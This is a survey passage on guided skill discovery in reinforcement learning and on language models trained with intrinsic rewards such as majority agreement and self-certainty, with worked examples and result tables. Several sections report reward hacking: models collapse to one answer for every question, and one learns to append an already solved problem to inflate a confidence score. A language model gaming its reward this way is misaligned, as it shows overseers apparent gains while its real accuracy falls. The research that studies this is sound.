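A few sample tasks can show which parts of the state matter. *Learning Skills Diverse in Value-Relevant Features* (Smith, Luketina and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cooking robot that learns to knock spices off a shelf in many distinguishable ways but adds none to the dish. Its method, DIVRS, first learns to predict future rewards on the sample tasks and compresses the features that these predictions share. It then trains skills with a discriminator that receives only the compressed features.

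For the Ant, the sample tasks were to reach three fixed goals, with a reward only on arrival. The researchers then placed ten new goals in a 4 × 4 metre area and used the best of 16 skills for each. DIVRS achieved an average return of 0.954 out of 1, compared with 0.360 for DIAYN and 0.972 for DIAYN with the x-y prior, so the three tasks were almost as useful as the hand-picked coordinates. Three may have been enough because the expected reward depends mainly on the distance to the goal, and the distances to three points that aren't in a line determine a position on the floor.

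The user has to choose tasks that depend on the relevant features, and the agent has to find the tasks' rewards often enough to learn from them. Smith and colleagues advise against the method when the relevant features are already known and easy to specify.

### Learning skills and the task together

Wayfarer, the method in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, does without a separate reward-free phase. Its skills are *options*, which are policies with a rule for when to stop. One network learns features of the screen that change slowly during play, such as which part of a building the character is in. For each feature u, Wayfarer trains one option to increase it and another to decrease it, with the reward

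r = u(x′) − u(x) or its negative,

where x and x′ are observations a few steps apart. As in METRA, the rewards for going somewhere and coming back cancel. A countdown timer also changes slowly, so the network learns to infer the agent's actions as well, which filters out irrelevant details as it does in ICM.

The main network chooses between single joystick actions and options according to the expected game score. The score affects when the agent uses an option, but not what the option does. Methods that learn from recorded play need data from parts of the game that only a good explorer could have reached. Wayfarer avoids this circular requirement by learning from its own play.

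On ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, options raised the median score 2.51-fold and the mean by 21% after 100 million frames. In *Private Eye*, one option learned to reach an important item that takes about 600 correct decisions in a row with single actions. Using options only to explore, without learning their value for the task, did worse overall. In *Pitfall!*, options learned to cross deadly puddles and climb out of holes, yet the agent never achieved a positive score, so even competent skills need a task reward that the agent can find. Wayfarer also trains anew for each game, so one period of practice does not serve many tasks.

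### What guidance can hide

Guidance can exclude useful behaviour as well as useless behaviour. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that SRSD learns only skills that are meaningful to people, though they consider this desirable for alignment. A person labelling clips might also have rejected the SMERL skill that later performed best under a strong push.

Guidance from examples can also be under-constrained, so a classifier trained on them may learn the wrong cue. Yang and colleagues found that DoDont's classifier distinguished normal postures from flips partly by the colour of the ground, so it gave high scores to bad postures that weren't in its training data. In another of their tests, ground colour was the right cue because it marked the area the robot had to avoid. The demonstrations alone didn't determine whether the classifier should use ground colour.

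The word "unsupervised" also covers very different amounts of help. Klemsdal and colleagues accept that their method is no longer strictly unsupervised, and the experts it uses were trained on the environment's own reward. In the COLLIE experiments, the same rule determined both the labels and the score. Such tests show that a small amount of information can convey a preference someone already has, but they provide little evidence about tasks nobody had in mind. Meta Motivo was tested more broadly, since some of its 45 rewards required behaviour unlike the recordings. It performed poorly on movements on the ground, which were far from anything in its data.

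## Language models trained on their own confidence or agreement

Language models also learn by reinforcement learning. The question is the state, the written response is the action, and the usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Ding (2026) points out in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that the key becomes harder to write as models approach expert ability. Some researchers therefore use an intrinsic reward instead, based on either agreement among the model's own answers or its confidence in what it writes, but both rewards can be high even when every answer is wrong.

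### Rewarding the majority answer

In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It writes N responses to each question, and the reward for a response y is

r(y) = 1 if its final answer is the most common of the N answers, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Six answers are 12, which is wrong, and four are 15, which is right. If the reward is agreement with the majority, each 12 gets 1 and each 15 gets 0, so all ten rewards are the opposite of what an answer key would give. GRPO, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each 12 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.6)/0.49 ≈ +0.82 and each 15 gets −1.22. The update therefore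 makes the wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads. Training usually includes a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from an earlier version of the model. If the majority answer has probability p and the penalty applies to the latest version, the best policy for the next round gives that answer a probability of

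p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, the probability of answering 12 rises from 0.6 to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that it converges on the first majority answer if that answer always keeps its majority and every update raises its probability. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already shown that a majority reward pushes the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

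If a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, it gets the maximum reward by always answering 12 to a question, or by always answering 15. Useful and useless solutions therefore get the same reward, and training favours whichever answer was most common at the start. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that giving the same answer to every question is also an optimal policy, because such a model always agrees with itself.

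### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025), rewards *self-certainty*:

r(y) = average of D(U ‖ p_t) over the tokens of y.

A token is a word or part of a word, p_t contains the model's probabilities for the token at position t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. D is the divergence from the section on empowerment. With a vocabulary of two tokens, the reward is 0 when the model gives each a probability of 50%, 0.51 at 90% and 10%, and 1.61 at 99% and 1%, whichever token is correct. The reward grows without limit as the unlikely token's probability approaches zero.

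Other confidence rewards favour particular kinds of bad writing. One is the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a worked solution of 100 tokens scores 0.37 and a guess of ten tokens scores 0.90. This reward therefore has the second of the two faults described at the start, because the behaviour that maximises it is useless. When He and colleagues trained a model on it, the responses became too short. Rewards for low entropy per token led the model to repeat itself. Training on self-certainty or the majority reward degraded the model more slowly.

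### The early gains

The majority reward produced large gains. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly. Llama-3.1-8B improved less, from 26.8% to 35.0% on average.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems to compare both intrinsic rewards with a reward based on an answer key. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH500) and two programming benchmarks.

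| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, the majority reward nearly matched the key. Self-certainty came slightly behind but did best on programming, which the training hadn't covered.

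Some of these gains come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. In the same experiments, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it had initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two effects for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500. After 20 steps of training on confidence, correct answers in the required format had risen from 260 to 288, but correct answers in any format had gone from 291 to 289, so the model was solving no more problems than before. After 40 steps, correct answers in any format had fallen to 261.

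Formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. TTRL's models ended up well above the initial accuracy of majority voting, by more than 20 percentage points in one test. Zuo and colleagues attribute part of this to a "lucky hit". Suppose the correct answer is 15, and a model gives ten answers: 12 twice, 15 once, and seven different wrong answers. The majority answer, 12, is wrong, but the seven scattered answers correctly earn 0, so seven of the ten rewards are right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the majority answer was initially right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Lucky hits can't be the whole explanation, because the only answer that training makes more likely in the example is still 12.

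### Longer training

The gains often don't last. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority reward on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 math problems. Accuracy on other benchmarks peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model's reward jumped. By then it was writing essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

He et al. tested five intrinsic rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, varying the main training settings. Nearly all the runs eventually got worse, and even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

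Self-certainty is also vulnerable to exploitation, although Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this when the reward came from the current model. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) retested Intuitor in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. On Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on a mathematics validation set fell to zero. Their method, SIF, sorts each response's tokens by certainty and compares responses in several certainty bands. A response earns a reward only if it wins enough bands against at least three quarters of the others. The table shows average accuracy on 12 benchmarks.

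| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 27.1 | 35.6 | 43.7 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| SIF, end of training | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Answer key | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

Except for SIF, the table gives each trained model's score at the point in training with the best validation accuracy, so it doesn't show Intuitor's collapse. Choosing that point requires an answer key, though a small one may be enough. Shafayat and colleagues found that they could stop training near the peak using answers to 1% of the DAPO problems.

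They also stabilised training by taking the majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed. Using a fixed model to score self-certainty had the opposite effect. When Zhao and colleagues used the original model to score responses, the model in training learned within about 100 steps to append a second, already solved problem, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. The results probably differ because extra text can raise a confidence score but can't change whether a final answer matches a stored one.

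### Sharpening what the model already tends to say

The leading explanation for both the gains and the collapse is *sharpening*, in which these rewards make the model more likely to give the answers it already prefers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, and gives its preferred answer to each question 60% of the time. If it prefers the right answer on 70 questions, its accuracy starts at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% and rises to 70% once it always gives its preferred answer. If it prefers the right answer on only 30, its accuracy starts at 46% and falls to 30%.

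He et al. tested this by training a model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Training on one problem also affects others. When He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong, its scores on two other benchmarks still improved. Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately can't explain this, or how TTRL's models outperformed their initial majority vote.

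Studies differ on which models benefit from this training. Zhang et al. found that models with higher initial entropy gained more, while models already tuned to follow instructions gained little. He et al. found that untuned models, despite their higher entropy, collapsed sooner than tuned ones. These results are compatible, because an uncertain model has more room to improve but is also easier to push towards a bad answer.

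He and colleagues used the collapse to test how well a model would learn from an answer key. They trained seven models on the majority reward until fewer than 1% of the rewards were correct, which took between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with a key. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as full training. It requires a key to check whether the rewards are correct, although they describe it as needing no answers. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reported that a formal account of when majority answers are reliable was still missing.

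### Why more questions can make it worse

With the majority reward, a larger training set can cause the collapse. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. This helps explain why TTRL worked on small benchmarks. Once all ten answers to a question agree, each reward equals the group's mean, so GRPO stops updating the model on that question. With only 30 questions, the model soon reaches that point on all of them.

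Ding explains the effect of size with a simplified model. Each of N questions has two possible answers, and the log-odds of the first answer to question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

The parameter uᵢ affects only question i, while v shifts the model towards the same answer on every question. Training updates each uᵢ using only its own question, which supplies 1/N of the training signal, but updates v using all of them. If the model leans towards one answer on half the questions and the other answer on the rest, their effects on v cancel. A slight imbalance can grow as long as the model is still undecided, which with three samples per question means that it gives neither answer a probability above about 79%.

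More questions mean slower learning on each one, so the model stays undecided for longer and the imbalance has more time to grow. The critical number of questions is approximately

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln[F*/F]),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) is the average push towards the preferred answer, and F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value of F. If p = 0.6, as in the ten-answer example, F is 0.048. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the critical number is about 660. Doubling λ lowers it to about 165.

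Ding confirmed the main predictions in simulations of this model and then trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but predictions for individual training runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse.

### Letting a program check the answers

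Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, also do without human-written questions and answers, but take the reward from outside the model. Their system, AZR, uses one language model in two roles. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As solver, it has to work out one missing part:

- the output, given the program and the input
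- an input that produces a given output
- a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

Suppose a program returns 15, and the solver predicts 12 six times and 15 four times. Checking the predictions against Python's output gives the four correct ones a reward of 1, no matter how often the solver predicts 12. A solver that always gives the same answer gets no reward on tasks with a different output.

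The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The task above earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the proposer wrote only programs that return 0, the solver would soon succeed every time and the proposer would earn nothing. Programs with random outputs could keep earning the proposer a reward, much as noise does under prediction-error rewards, so AZR runs each program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

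AZR started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics. Its combined average of 50.4% was higher than the 48.6% scored by the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems. But that model started from the general version of Qwen, and AZR reached only about 46.8% when it started from the same version.

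The check doesn't remove every ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues call the third kind of task "under-constrained" because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. If 1 gives 1 and 2 gives 4, the program could compute x² or 3x − 2. AZR therefore adds a written description of the program and tests the solution on hidden examples, such as 3 giving 9. The Python check also doesn't measure whether a task is worth learning, and the proposer's reward depends only on how difficult the task is for the solver.

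Checks can also supplement a vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong but popular answer gains votes from round to round under TTRL, and uses an external tool to correct it. This works only for things a tool can check, such as calculations, programs and formal proofs.

### How far the comparison with robots goes

An Ant that holds slightly different poses fully meets DIAYN's objective, and a language model that gives the same answer to every question fully meets the majority reward's. DIAYN at least requires different codes to lead to different states, whereas the majority reward doesn't require different questions to have different answers. Ding added a bonus for varied answers across a batch of questions. Rewarding agreement lowers H(answer | question) and the bonus raises H(answer), so together they tend to increase the mutual information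 between questions and answers. But, as in the earlier example of swapped goals, mutual information stays the same if the model swaps the right answers to two questions. In Ding's Transformer, the bonus stopped the drift towards a single answer, but the network then collapsed in a different way and still lost accuracy.

A pretrained language model differs from an untrained Ant at the start of training. The Ant can't walk, so its reward has to produce walking from random movements. The language model may already give the right answer more often than any other, in which case making its most common answers more likely is enough to improve its accuracy. This is why stopping early can preserve a real gain.

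Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested how much this prior knowledge matters. Qwen models, which had seen a lot of mathematics and science in pretraining, improved in those subjects even with intrinsic rewards, but Llama models generally didn't. The researchers then pretrained Llama-3.2-3B further on mathematics and fine-tuned it on worked reasoning. After that it could learn from intrinsic rewards, very few examples or partly wrong answer keys, none of which had worked before. Fine-tuning on the final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning, was not enough.
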